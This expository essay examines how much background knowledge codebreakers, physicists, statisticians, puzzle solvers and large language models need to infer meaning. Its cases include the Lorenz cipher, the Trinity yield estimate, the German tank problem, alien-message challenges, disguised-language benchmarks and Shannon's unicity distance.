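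On 30 August 1941 the Vienna station sent Athens two long messages that began with the same twelve letters, HQIBPEXEZMUG. The British had guessed that these letters gave the machine's settings. Both messages contained the same report, with different spacing and punctuation. John Tiltman, a senior codebreaker at Bletchley Park, worked out the text of both and recovered 3,976 characters of key.

This first step depended heavily on knowledge of the setting. Tiltman guessed German phrases such as SPRUCHNUMMER ("message number"), according to the University of Virginia's *Breaking Fish* (2006). According to Codes and Ciphers' *The Lorenz Cipher*, he also knew that two messages with the same key would be valuable, because he knew of the Vernam system, an earlier teleprinter cipher that added a key in the same way. A fault had also helped him match letters with signals. One day in July, the first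 of the five signals failed, and the name Heinrich, which operators used to spell out the letter H, arrived as H/INRICH.

The second step needed no German, because the key came from wheels inside the machine. Colleagues studied the key for about three months without success before Bill Tutte, a recent chemistry graduate, received a copy. He started with the first signal of each key character, which gave him a string of zeros and ones.

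A wheel with a fixed pattern around its rim repeats that pattern after every full turn. If an analyst writes the string in rows as long as one turn, the rows match. If the rows are one symbol too long, the pattern slides one place to the left in each new row. Here is an invented wheel with five positions and the pattern 11010:

| Rows of six | Rows of five |
|---|---|
| 110101 | 11010 |
| 101011 | 11010 |
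| 010110 | 11010 |

Tutte did not know how long to make the rows. In the twelve-letter groups, eleven of the places seemed to allow 25 different letters and the last only 23, so he thought a wheel might have 23 or 25 positions. He tested both at once with rows of 23 × 25 = 575 symbols, since a pattern that repeats every 23 or every 25 symbols also repeats every 575.

He found few repeats down the columns but many along a diagonal, as in the left-hand column of the table, so he tried rows of 574. These gave many repeated groups of five or six symbols. He then tried 41, a prime factor of 574, and the match improved again; 41 was the number of positions on the first wheel.

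The real string was harder to read than the invented one because it was the sum of two wheels' patterns. The wheel with 41 positions moved at every character, while the one with 43 sometimes stood still. While the second wheel stood still, it added the same symbol each time, so that stretch of the string matched the first wheel's pattern, either unchanged or with its zeros and ones swapped.

Tutte's colleagues joined in and analysed the other four signals. They found five wheels that moved at every character, five that either all moved or all stood still, and two that controlled this second group. *Breaking Fish* claims that the British already knew this layout, but Tutte describes it as a discovery. Until then the codebreakers had only guessed that there were twelve wheels.

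His colleagues thought he had been lucky. He replied that rows of 575 would have worked directly on the fifth signal, because its regular wheel had 23 positions.

Of the codebreaking cases in this comparison, Tutte's came closest to inference without knowledge of people. But he could start only because someone who knew German had extracted the key. He also benefited from two mistakes by the Germans, who sent two long messages with the same key and chose wheel patterns with too many long runs of the same symbol. He thought they would have got away with either mistake alone. After they corrected the patterns, his method failed on the next 1,000 characters of key.

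Even with the machine's structure known, the British had to find its settings for each message. Tutte later devised a statistical method for this, and it brought German back in. He looked at whether each of the first two signals changed from one character to the next. In military German he expected both to change, or neither, about 60% of the time. The irregular wheels did the same about 70% of the time. At the correct setting of the first two regular wheels, the ciphertext should therefore agree with them in

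0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of places, against about 50% at a wrong setting. With a long enough message, an analyst could try all 41 × 31 = 1,271 settings and pick the best. If the German figure had been 50% instead of 60%, the agreement would have been 50% at every setting, and the method would have revealed nothing.

### The energy of the first atomic explosion

The British physicist G. I. Taylor seems to have needed only physics to estimate the energy of the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, from photographs that the US government had released. He published the calculation in 1950.

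Suppose the radius R of the fireball depends only on the energy E, the density ρ of the surrounding air and the time t since the explosion. Energy has the units kg·m²/s², and density has the units kg/m³. The only way to combine density, radius and time into an energy is

E ≈ ρR⁵/t²

The fireball was about 140 m in radius after 0.025 seconds, and air has a density of about 1.2 kg/m³. The formula gives about 1.03 × 10¹⁴ joules, or roughly 25 kilotons of TNT. Units alone cannot determine whether the formula needs an extra numerical factor. Taylor calculated the factor from the theory of shock waves and found about 0.86 for air under ordinary conditions, which lowers the result to 21 kilotons. His published figure was about 17 kilotons. The official figure was 21 for many years, and a reanalysis in 2021 put the yield at about 25.

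The estimate is very sensitive to the radius. Reading 130 m instead of 140 m would lower it from 25 kilotons to 17, and a factor-of-two error in the scale would change it by a factor of 32.

Taylor could measure the radius at known times because each photograph had a scale in metres and a time printed on it, and he knew what the labels meant. Without the scale, he could have checked that the radius grew as the two-fifths power of time, but he could not have calculated the energy. A falling object in the same film might have given him a scale, since it drops 4.9 m in the first second on Earth, but only if he knew how fast the film ran.

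He also knew roughly what answer to expect. President Truman had announced in August 1945 that the Hiroshima bomb was more powerful than 20,000 tons of TNT. Taylor's formula did not use that figure, but it would have let him catch a gross mistake.

### Counting tanks from serial numbers

During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured equipment. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the Allies capture five at random, numbered 14, 37, 52, 81 and 90. The factory must have made at least 90 tanks, and probably made more, because the newest tank is probably not among the five.

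There are 85 uncaptured numbers below 90, which the five captured ones divide into five gaps averaging 17. A reasonable guess is that the gap above 90 is about as long, which gives a total of 107. In general, if m is the highest number and k is how many tanks the Allies have captured, the estimate is

m + m/k − 1

With only five tanks, the typical error is about 18. More captures reduce it quickly.

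Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who had worked on such estimates, compared them in 1947 with conventional intelligence and with German production records that became available after the war. These are their figures for monthly tank production:

| Month | Serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
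| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The statisticians did far better with less information about Germany. But the formula assumes that the factory numbers its products consecutively from a known starting point. If the factory had skipped from 100 to 1,001, perhaps to confuse the enemy, the estimate could have been several times too high. This assumption is about how people run factories, and we would have no reason to expect it from physics.

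Analysts could partly test whether serial numbers were consecutive by looking for gaps in a large sample. They found gearbox numbers especially useful because these ran in unbroken sequences, while chassis and engine numbers were harder to interpret.

The analysts also estimated how many Panther tanks Germany made in February 1944 by examining the wheels of two captured ones. Marks on the wheels let them estimate how many moulds were in use, and British wheel makers told them how many wheels a mould could produce. Their estimate was 270 tanks, compared with 276 in the German records. They needed the wheel makers' knowledge of the trade to turn the statistical estimate of moulds into a number of tanks.

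### Invented alien messages

The Lorenz machine, the bomb photographs and the tanks all came from humans the solvers understood fairly well. Some people have tried to test inference about less familiar sources by inventing messages from aliens.

In the summer of 2022, a member of an online forum posted a 16,760-byte file to test the idea behind Yudkowsky's story. The task was to find the process that had generated the file. The poster allowed two weeks, but forum members solved it in two days.

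Participants noticed that the bytes formed groups of eight and worked out that each group was a number. They found the rule after seeing that many numbers were half of an earlier one and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and the program works through it from the beginning, taking two neighbouring numbers x and y at a time. If neither is larger than 2 in size, it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end of the list. Otherwise it adds half of x and moves on by one place. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 produce 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. One participant wrote a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

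The rule contains no information about people, but the file stored its numbers as 64-bit floating point, a standard format that most computers can read. The solver said knowing this had saved a lot of time. The author regretted choosing the format, and suspected the alien backstory had also made many participants reject that format at first. The file was also easier because it recorded every step of the process instead of a few measurements from a larger system.

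A harder follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that contained only basic operations on whole numbers and lists but took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one". Nobody had posted a solution there by May 2024, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. This may be partly because many people had just spent their effort on the first file and weren't interested in another. But it also fits the author's explanation that the first file was easy because each number depended simply on two earlier ones. A short rule is much harder to find when its output lacks such simple relationships.

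In a related contest, the file contained a disguised picture. One participant recognised a picture while still grouping the bits wrongly, which the contest's author had not expected, and could then use it to check further guesses about the format. The participant worked out that the bits came in groups of seven, each with a check bit, and that the colours were arranged in a way that digital cameras use. The picture was a stock photograph of bismuth, a metal that forms colourful crystals.

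#### Messages that help their readers

Astronomers have tested the kind of message that an alien sender might design to be understood. Heller (2017) recounts in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* that in 1962 the radio astronomer Frank Drake sent colleagues a picture encoded in binary digits. Only Bernard Oliver replied. He had seen that the message was a picture and sent back one of his own, showing an olive in a martini glass. But Drake's picture was hard for even an educated human to interpret. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had found the message in a puzzle magazine decoded it.

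René Heller, an astrophysicist, posted a much longer message on social media on 26 April 2016. Its length, 1,902,341 bits, is the product of three primes, 7, 359 and 757. The bits form seven pages, each 359 bits wide and 757 high. The first page shows a frame, the next two introduce counting and prime numbers, and the other four contain pictures of a wave, an alien, a transmitter and some planets. Numbers above the pictures give lengths and times in units based on physical constants.

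Heller received the first solutions the next day and had 66 correct ones by 3 June. About half the solvers worked independently, while the rest used online discussions and spoilers. Heller had also offered three hints, which gave away the prime factors, the picture format and the number of pages. In *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, collinsmark reported solving the puzzle in a few hours and suggested displaying the digits in a web browser and changing the window's width until the picture appears. Like Tutte, a solver using this method searches for a row length, and spots the pattern by eye.

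Solvers needed more help to work out what the numbers meant. The two numbers above the alien convert to 2.45 m and 180 years, and were meant to represent its height and lifespan. Heller's published questions had asked for the aliens' "typical body height" and "typical lifetime", so solvers knew what to look for. He accepts that people might have read the numbers differently without the questions. Many mistook the time above the wave for the wave's period, when it was meant to be the 50 years that the message had supposedly travelled.

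In *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009), Busch wrote a message without pictures, about 75,000 bits long not counting repetitions, and Reddick tried to decode it with little more than pencil and paper. She noticed that two blocks of digits were much more common than the others and occurred almost equally often, and concluded that they were opening and closing brackets. She then identified the equals sign from statements that had the same number on both sides of another symbol. Busch used further statements to teach arithmetic.

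The most difficult step was from mathematics to physics. Busch used ratios that are the same in any units, such as the proton's mass divided by the electron's, about 1,836. Once Reddick recognised these, she could identify particles, then atoms and water, and finally the Sun and the planets. She decoded the message accurately in about 12 hours.

This is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's side than Heller's test is, because Reddick worked out meanings for the symbols without pictures or questions. Knowledge of physics was enough to connect them with real objects. However, Busch had designed the message to teach its reader, and Busch and Reddick had learned the same kind of mathematics and physics. Reddick also knew beforehand that it was not a picture message like those earlier senders had used.

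#### A Sign in Space

In May 2023 a spacecraft orbiting Mars sent Earth a message for *A Sign in Space*, a project led by the artist Daniela de Paulis. According to the European Space Agency's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio signal in ten days. The SETI Institute, which took part in the project, says it took only a week and credits people experienced with software for processing radio signals. The message appeared as five clusters of white dots on a black background.

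On 7 June 2024, more than a year after the transmission, father and daughter Ken and Keli Chaffin sent de Paulis the solution. They treated the dots as the starting state of a cellular automaton. The SETI Institute reports that they followed instructions in the message's header to divide the grid into two-by-two blocks of cells and rotate any block that contained a single dot. After 6,625 rounds, the 625 dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, which are building blocks of proteins. The diagrams lasted for only one round.

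A solver who had never seen a chemical diagram could have run the same program without realising that this round was special. Ken Chaffin called the notation universal but qualified the claim with "(hopefully)". The diagrams show atoms and bonds, which are the same everywhere, but chemists chose how to draw them.

Nobody has established what the sender meant by the amino acids. ESA says the interpretation remains open, as with any artwork, and *SETI Post-Detection Futures* (2025) lists the project as ongoing. The lack of an answer is weak evidence about the limits of inference, because de Paulis wanted people to find different meanings and may never have had a single one in mind.

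### From patterns to meanings

These cases sort as follows:

| Case | Physical knowledge | General knowledge of people | Knowledge of the setting | Records on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz: finding the key | Adding signals | Operators reuse settings | German; the Vernam system | Earlier messages |
| Lorenz: finding the wheels | Repeating patterns | Engineers build machines from repeating parts | How many letters each setting allowed | The recovered key |
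| Trinity | Units; shock waves | None | Metres and seconds | The printed scale and times |
| German tanks | Statistics | People number things in order | Which parts had unbroken numbering | Captured serial numbers |
| The 2022 file | Arithmetic | Puzzle setters prefer short rules | A standard number format | None |
| Heller's message | Primes; physical constants | People recognise pictures of bodies | His questions and hints | The signal's wavelength and distance |
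| Busch's message | Arithmetic; physics; chemistry | Teachers start with simple examples | That it was not a known picture format | The Sun's composition |
| *A Sign in Space* | Cellular automata; chemistry | A sender wants a recognisable result | Radio software; chemical diagrams | None |

Structural inference can find how long a pattern is, how its parts fit together and sometimes the exact rule that produced it. Computers can now automate some of this. In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested a method on a message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974. The message has 1,679 bits, which form a picture 23 bits wide and 73 high. Their program arranged the bits at many different widths and measured how complex each arrangement was. The arrangement with the correct width was unusually simple,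 even after the researchers had inverted about 1.5% of the bits.

The program needed no information about how the senders had encoded the picture. But the picture shows a human figure, a DNA molecule and the telescope, and Zenil and colleagues say that its meaning would be essentially impossible to recognise without human context. Finding the right width shows which bits belong next to one another, but not that a group of them depicts a person.

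The same limit applies to data that nobody designed as a message. Suppose a file contains readings from the sensors of an unknown machine. An analyst might discover that the layout repeats every 20 bytes and that one of the readings usually changes slowly. That would be enough to compress the file, but the slow reading could be a temperature or a fuel level. To tell which, the analyst needs some information that links the data to the outside world.

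Physics can sometimes provide that connection, as it did for Reddick when she recognised the ratio of two masses. It helps most with things that physical laws fix everywhere, and much less with things that people choose, such as the German word for "message number" or the order in which a factory numbers its gearboxes.

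## How much does performance fall when the knowledge is taken away?

Historical cases rarely show how much background knowledge contributed, because solvers who knew different things usually also faced different problems. An experiment can keep the problem the same and withhold some of the knowledge. Luo and colleagues did something close to this when they had a program compare one Gothic text with closely and more distantly related languages. Other researchers have since disguised familiar languages to test large language models, and disguised the objects in a video game to test people.

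### Puzzles in a respelled language

Linguistics olympiads are contests for school students. A typical puzzle gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the student must work out the grammar and translate new ones. The puzzles don't require prior knowledge of the language, but a language model may have it anyway. GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so a Welsh puzzle is a poor test of whether it can work out Welsh grammar from examples.

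To deal with this, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, respelled 82 puzzles from the UK contest. They swapped letters for other letters, removed the names of languages and places, and made up to six versions of each puzzle. They could not swap letters freely, because some puzzles depend on how sounds are related. Turkish, for example, has an ending that means "without", and its vowel depends on the vowel before it. After e or i the ending is -siz, and after o or u it is -suz. A fair respelling has to keep these pairs of vowels together. Here is an invented one that exchanges e and i with o and u, and also changes the consonants:

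| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| House | ev | op |
| Without a house | evsiz | opzuv |
| Salt | tuz | siv |
| Without salt | tuzsuz | sivziv |

A solver can find the same rule in either column, but knowing Turkish helps only with the first.

The researchers left people's names unchanged, as well as borrowed words that helped solvers get started. In a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants had begun by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box".

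In the March 2026 version of the paper, the best score fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the respelled ones. The 48% was GPT-5's score, with 81% on the easiest level and no more than 31% on the hardest. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

About four-fifths of the score therefore remained without knowledge of the language, and even the missing fifth may overstate what that knowledge contributed. Khouja and colleagues tested 172 people who spoke only English on six of the easier puzzles, half in the original spelling and half respelled. Participants averaged 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the respelled versions, even though they had almost no knowledge of languages such as Kabyle or Warlpiri to lose. The researchers suspect that the stranger-looking words made participants try less hard, and participants did tend to spend less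 time on the respelled puzzles.

If odd spelling lowers a language model's score as much as a person's, about half of the 11-point fall in the best scores may be unrelated to knowing the language. This estimate is rough because only half the participants beat random guessing and the six puzzles were easier than most of the set. But on those six, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost about as much as the people did.

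The link between large drops and well-documented languages is better evidence that knowledge inflates the original scores. When the researchers disguised puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, scores fell by 57 to 59 percentage points. *Think Fast* (2026), which used the same puzzles, says that a model's memory can make translation trivial in the more common languages.

Khouja and colleagues used a language's number of speakers to estimate how much text in that language a model was trained on. On the two hardest levels, disguising the language lowered models' scores more when it had more speakers. This may be because models that cannot work out a hard puzzle guess from what they learned about the language in training. Number of speakers is only a rough guide, since some widely spoken languages have little writing online.

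The researchers also tested two other explanations for the drop. One was that models had memorised the published answers, but scores fell in a similar way on five puzzles from 2025 that had not yet appeared online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, fell from 25% to 15%. The other was that the respelling broke up the familiar chunks of letters in which models process text, but when one model was made to process the puzzles letter by letter, its scores did not improve on either version.

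The models were also inconsistent across versions of the same question, although every version requires the same steps. GPT-5's score falls from 48% to 29% if only its worst result on each question counts.

### The translations that every puzzle supplies

Every puzzle comes with translations that its setter chose to let a student find all the rules. Solving one therefore doesn't show that reasoning can largely replace knowledge of a language. Scholars of Linear A have no such translations. Even the Rosetta Stone was a less convenient guide, because nobody wrote it to teach hieroglyphs.

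As a control, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve each puzzle and asked two older models the questions anyway. On the respelled puzzles, GPT-4o scored 2% and Llama 3.3 scored 3%, mostly on questions with answers that are easy to guess. GPT-4o scored 8% on the original puzzles, partly because it could translate without the examples. For instance, it gave the correct Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales."

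*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a finer version of this test, which deletes individual examples and records which questions depend on them. Deleting examples removes evidence from the puzzle itself, rather than the prior knowledge that respelling removes. The models could do without much of that knowledge because the puzzles contained enough evidence.

### Ordinary text in a disguised language

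Ordinary text is much harder than a puzzle, because nobody has selected it to teach the reader a language. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, by replacing each vowel with another vowel and each consonant with another consonant throughout. The Spanish for "This is an example sentence", *Esta es una frase de ejemplo*, became *Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó* in the disguised version, which they called Serra. Serra kept the grammar and vocabulary of Spanish, but in a form the model had never seen.

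They then asked GPT-5.1 to translate passages of news, speech, fiction and social media posts into English. Given only the disguised text, it wrote fluent English unrelated to the original. A French passage about a brother who had torn everything out became a remark about a small, dark house that was warm in winter.

Next they added, in stages, dictionary meanings for the words, three translated passages similar to the one in question, the basic forms of the words, labels for features such as tense and number, and notes on word order. The table gives average scores on chrF, which measures how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a correct one.

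| What GPT-5.1 had | chrF score |
|---|---|
| The disguised text alone | 26 |
| The disguised text and all the aids | 42 |
| The undisguised text | 61 |

Any two English passages share many letter sequences, so a chrF score of 26 means almost nothing. On a stricter measure that counts matching words and phrases, the text alone scored below 5 out of 100 in every language. All the aids together recovered a little under half of the chrF points lost to the disguise.

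That makes the translations sound better than they were. Bafna and colleagues had a language model grade them by listing errors, and only 11.9% of those made with all the aids scored above the worst possible mark. The researchers also read samples in four of the languages and judged the output unusable. Translating from English into the disguised languages went even worse.

Some of the mistakes came from gaps in the aids. "Parasocial relationships" became "paranoid relationships" because the dictionary search had returned a similar-looking word. At other times GPT-5.1 did not use a meaning it had been given, or failed to interpret an idiom from its individual words. When the researchers used Google Translate as a nearly complete dictionary, the translations into English improved but were still much worse than those from undisguised text.

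#### Knowledge that the model had but did not use

The disguise stopped GPT-5.1 from recognising that the text was French, but the model still knew French. Replacing letters leaves many patterns intact, such as how often each letter occurs and which letters tend to follow it. AZdecrypt used such patterns to help solve the second Zodiac cipher, which was much harder than a simple substitution.

Bafna and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.1 could do the same. They gave it 150 disguised passages in five languages and told it to guess the language, work out the cipher, decode the text and translate it. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, it mostly guessed English. It often identified Polish correctly, but it did not recover the original text in any of the five languages. In many cases it translated the English dictionary meanings supplied with the passage into the language it had guessed.

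The low scores come from one model that knew French but failed to connect that knowledge with the text, so they do not show what a solver could achieve without knowing French. A program that tested one candidate language after another, as Luo and colleagues' did for lost languages, might have found the connection. Bafna and colleagues accept that a language model might also find it with suitable training, more text and more specific instructions.

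In another respect, the test was too easy. The researchers introduced disguised Spanish as a newly discovered Romance language and always supplied a list of the names in each passage. Scholars of Iberian and Linear A know less than this about the languages they study.

### Ciphers and improbable messages

Language models also rely on expectations about what a message is likely to say. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They told it the number of places, so it could in principle have decoded each letter without understanding the message. But it decoded 51% of the messages correctly when they were probable sequences of words and only 13% when they were improbable.

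GPT-4 also did better with familiar ciphers. A cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet is over 100 times as common on the internet as one that shifts each letter 12 places. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," a plausible but made-up sentence whose first four words each have the right number of letters.

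Such an expectation works like the priors in Turing's calculations, but GPT-4 gave it too much weight. The letters determined the answer, so an unlikely message should have been no harder to decode than a likely one. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 improved when it wrote out its steps. Its accuracy on single words, which had been zero for most shifts, rose to an average of 32%.

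Later models relied on the same shortcut. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 of them on nine ciphers. In each test, the model had to infer the rule from three messages and their encrypted forms. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decoded 45% of new messages exactly, and OpenAI's o1 decoded 41%. Models often replaced a word with a synonym, an error that decoding letter by letter would not produce.

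The researchers then took the 40 most predictable messages and added noise to make them harder to guess. Claude 3.5's score fell from 59% to 25%, and the smaller o1-mini's fell from 24% to 6%. Noise may also make a message harder to copy exactly, so the loss of predictability may not explain the whole drop.

Knowing which cipher was in use also helped. When Li, Pei and colleagues named the cipher, the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose by about 32 points, while Claude 3.5's rose by only about 5.

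Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, looked at familiarity more directly by giving the models no examples. Claude 3.5 decoded 98% of messages whose letters were shifted three places and 96% of those in Morse code, but none in Bacon's cipher. Like Morse code, Bacon's cipher uses a fixed table and needs no key, but it is much rarer. Maskey and colleagues conclude that such models can read only the ciphers that occur in their training text. Bacon's cipher also turns each letter into five, which may have added to the difficulty.

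These models are now old. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 191 tasks based on real cryptographic designs. The models solved a large majority of the first-tier tasks, which use designs that experts have already broken.

To test whether the models had rediscovered those attacks or remembered them, the researchers included AIMer, a scheme with an efficient attack that became public only after the models' training data ended. No model reproduced the attack. The models could recover the secret only under easier conditions and with far more data than the attack needs. One scheme is not enough to settle how much of their success was memory. The result resembles Rejewski's fallback plan for Enigma, in which more intercepts would have made up for the missing documents.

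### A video game with the objects disguised

Disguise can also show how much people depend on what they already know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a small game in which a figure climbs ladders, fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They told players which keys to press but not what the goal was. A different group of 120 people played each version. The layout and the shortest route stayed the same, while the researchers changed how things looked:

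| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space made to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
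| All these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players of the original could guess the goal from the pictures because they knew what keys are for.

That knowledge saved players about two and a half minutes. Decoys that hid which blocks were real objects added more than three further minutes. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions mattered more than specific facts about keys and spikes. Players assumed that a distinct object is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Neither assumption is about people, and a reasoner could learn both by watching the physical world.

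With every cue hidden, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Even then, players had some useful knowledge, because they still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the figure left.

The researchers also compared people with a computer program on a simpler game. The program learned by trial and error and was built to favor situations it had not encountered before. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the normal version and 6,500 for a disguised one. The program needed about 4 million for each. It had no background knowledge, so the disguise made no difference.

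Even in the disguised game, the program needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. Some of that gap must come from knowledge that the disguise did not remove, and some may come from people being better learners than a 2018 program. The experiment cannot separate the two.

### Games without instructions

Newer AI models have taken a related test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. The designers tried to avoid anything that requires language or cultural knowledge, such as the meaning of a key. People can solve all the games.

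When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. That result applies only to the models available at the time.

Even a high score would not show that a model can do without background knowledge, because its developers may have trained it on similar games. People also designed these games for other people to solve, so it helps to know puzzle designers' habits, such as making the first level easy.

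### What the disguises left in place

Sorting the experiments by the four kinds of knowledge shows what each one hid:

| Experiment | Physical knowledge | General knowledge of people | Knowledge of the setting | Records on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LingOly-TOO* | Kept | Kept | The language hidden | Translations supplied |
| *RASHID* | Kept | Kept | The language hidden, but its family named | List of names; other aids in some tests |
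| *CipherBank* with noise | Kept | Kept | Usual wording made less reliable | Three worked examples |
| Disguised video game | Gravity kept; cues about objects hidden | Kept | Meanings of pictures hidden | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Kept | Kept | No words or familiar symbols | None |

None of these experiments removed general knowledge about people. In one respelled puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed that the verb prefixes seemed to agree with the subject, and it went on to answer correctly. Knowing that human languages have verbs and subjects, and often mark one to match the other, helps a solver look for such a pattern. Respelling the puzzle did not remove what Claude 3.7 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. To remove that knowledge, developers would have to leave the relevant writing out of a model's training.

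The learning program in Dubey and colleagues' simpler game is the only solver here that began without any knowledge of people. It also began without knowing about objects or gravity, so we can't tell from its 4 million actions how much harder the game would be for a solver that understood the physical world but had never learned about people.

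## Can theory say how much shared background is needed?

A mathematical model specifies exactly what the solver knows, so it can exclude knowledge that the experiments with disguised languages could not remove. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon used such a model to calculate how much enciphered text a codebreaker needs before only one reading remains.

### Twenty-eight letters

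A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout the message. The key is the list of replacements. There are 26! such lists, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so picking out the right one takes

log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits

The codebreaker gets these bits from the redundancy of English, which is the information that each letter could have carried but doesn't. If all sequences of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. In ordinary English it carries only about 1.5, because readers can often guess what comes next. After a q, for example, they expect a u. The other 3.2 bits are redundant. After N letters, the number of wrong keys that still turn the ciphertext into sensible English is roughly

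2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

*Theoretical Security*, a set of lecture notes by Pommerening, estimates how much ciphertext is needed to determine the key of a simple substitution cipher. It divides the 88.4 bits needed to specify a key by the 3.2 bits of redundancy in each letter of English, which gives 27.6 letters. With the same figures, about 22 million wrong keys would still fit a 20-letter ciphertext, but on average fewer than one would fit 28 letters.

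Shannon reached nearly the same answer, about 27 letters, from different figures. He put the redundancy at only about 2.3 bits a letter, because he counted only patterns spanning at most about eight letters. But he also had less of the key to determine, because a short message doesn't use every letter of the alphabet. A message of 27 letters contains about 14 different ones. Specifying the replacements for 14 letters takes about 60 bits, which at 2.3 bits a letter requires 26 letters of text. His estimate matched experience with real ciphers, where 30 letters nearly always had a single solution and it was usually easy to find several for 20.

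These figures measure information but not the work of finding the key. Shannon estimated that a machine trying a million keys a second would take trillions of years to find the right one. Codebreakers finish sooner because they can test part of a key at a time, for instance by guessing which symbol stands for E.

### A solver who knows no English

The calculation assumes that the solver can recognise sensible English. If the ciphertext is XQQX, a solver who knows the type of cipher can tell that the first and last letters of the message are the same and that the middle two are the same. There are 26 × 25 = 650 strings with that pattern. A solver who knows English can narrow them to a handful, such as NOON, DEED, PEEP and TOOT, but one who doesn't has no reason to prefer NOON to ZKKZ.

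Shannon proved that this holds for messages of any length. If all keys are equally likely, the ciphertext reveals only the pattern of repeated letters. Seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the relative odds of the messages that share that pattern. A codebreaker who thought NOON five times as likely as TOOT beforehand should still think so.

Someone with no English could therefore count the symbols in a long message, find the most common ones and list every repeated group, and still not know which key was right. Shannon shows how much the same count helps someone with a table of English letter frequencies. If a message of 200 letters lets a codebreaker sort the symbols into four groups from common to rare, the number of possible keys falls from about 4 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁴.

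Partial knowledge of English falls between these extremes. Shannon proved that, in ciphers of this kind, each letter of text reduces the uncertainty about the key by at most its redundancy. This sets a minimum length of text for each level of knowledge. The middle rows of the table use his later measurements of English.

| What the solver knows | Usable redundancy per letter | Fewest letters that could fix the whole key |
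|---|---|---|
| Nothing about English | 0 bits | No number is enough |
| How common each letter is | 0.56 bits | 158 |
| Also which letters tend to follow which | 1.14 bits | 78 |
| Everything that makes English predictable | 3.2 bits | 28 |

The real requirements are higher, because J and X are about equally rare and a solver who knew only the frequencies would need a much longer message to tell them apart. But the table helps explain why AZdecrypt could solve part of Zodiac's second cipher without cribs once it had statistics on longer sequences of letters.

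General knowledge of people can also help. A solver who knew that speakers of most languages alternate vowels and consonants could probably sort the symbols into those two groups, much as Kober sorted the signs of Linear B, but the sorting would not show which vowel was E.

Not knowing which language the sender used is a much smaller problem, provided the solver knows the candidates. Another of Shannon's theorems implies that choosing among 1,000 languages adds at most log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits of uncertainty, which the solver can offset with about three more letters at 3.2 bits each. This is why testing a text against many known languages in turn can be worthwhile. The solver can't make this calculation without a description of the right language. Shannon gives the example of an intercepted message between Martian invaders, for which he thought the prior probabilities would be "so uncertain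 as to be devoid of significance".

### Translating without a bilingual text

A person translating an unknown language has a harder task than a codebreaker, because the speakers may also talk about unfamiliar things. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues ask when someone could translate such a language without any bilingual text. They belong to Project CETI, which studies how sperm whales communicate.

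Goldwasser and colleagues start with a set of possible translators, which are rules that turn each text in the source language into an English one. They assume that one of these rules is correct, meaning that it gives the translations that someone fluent in both languages would give.

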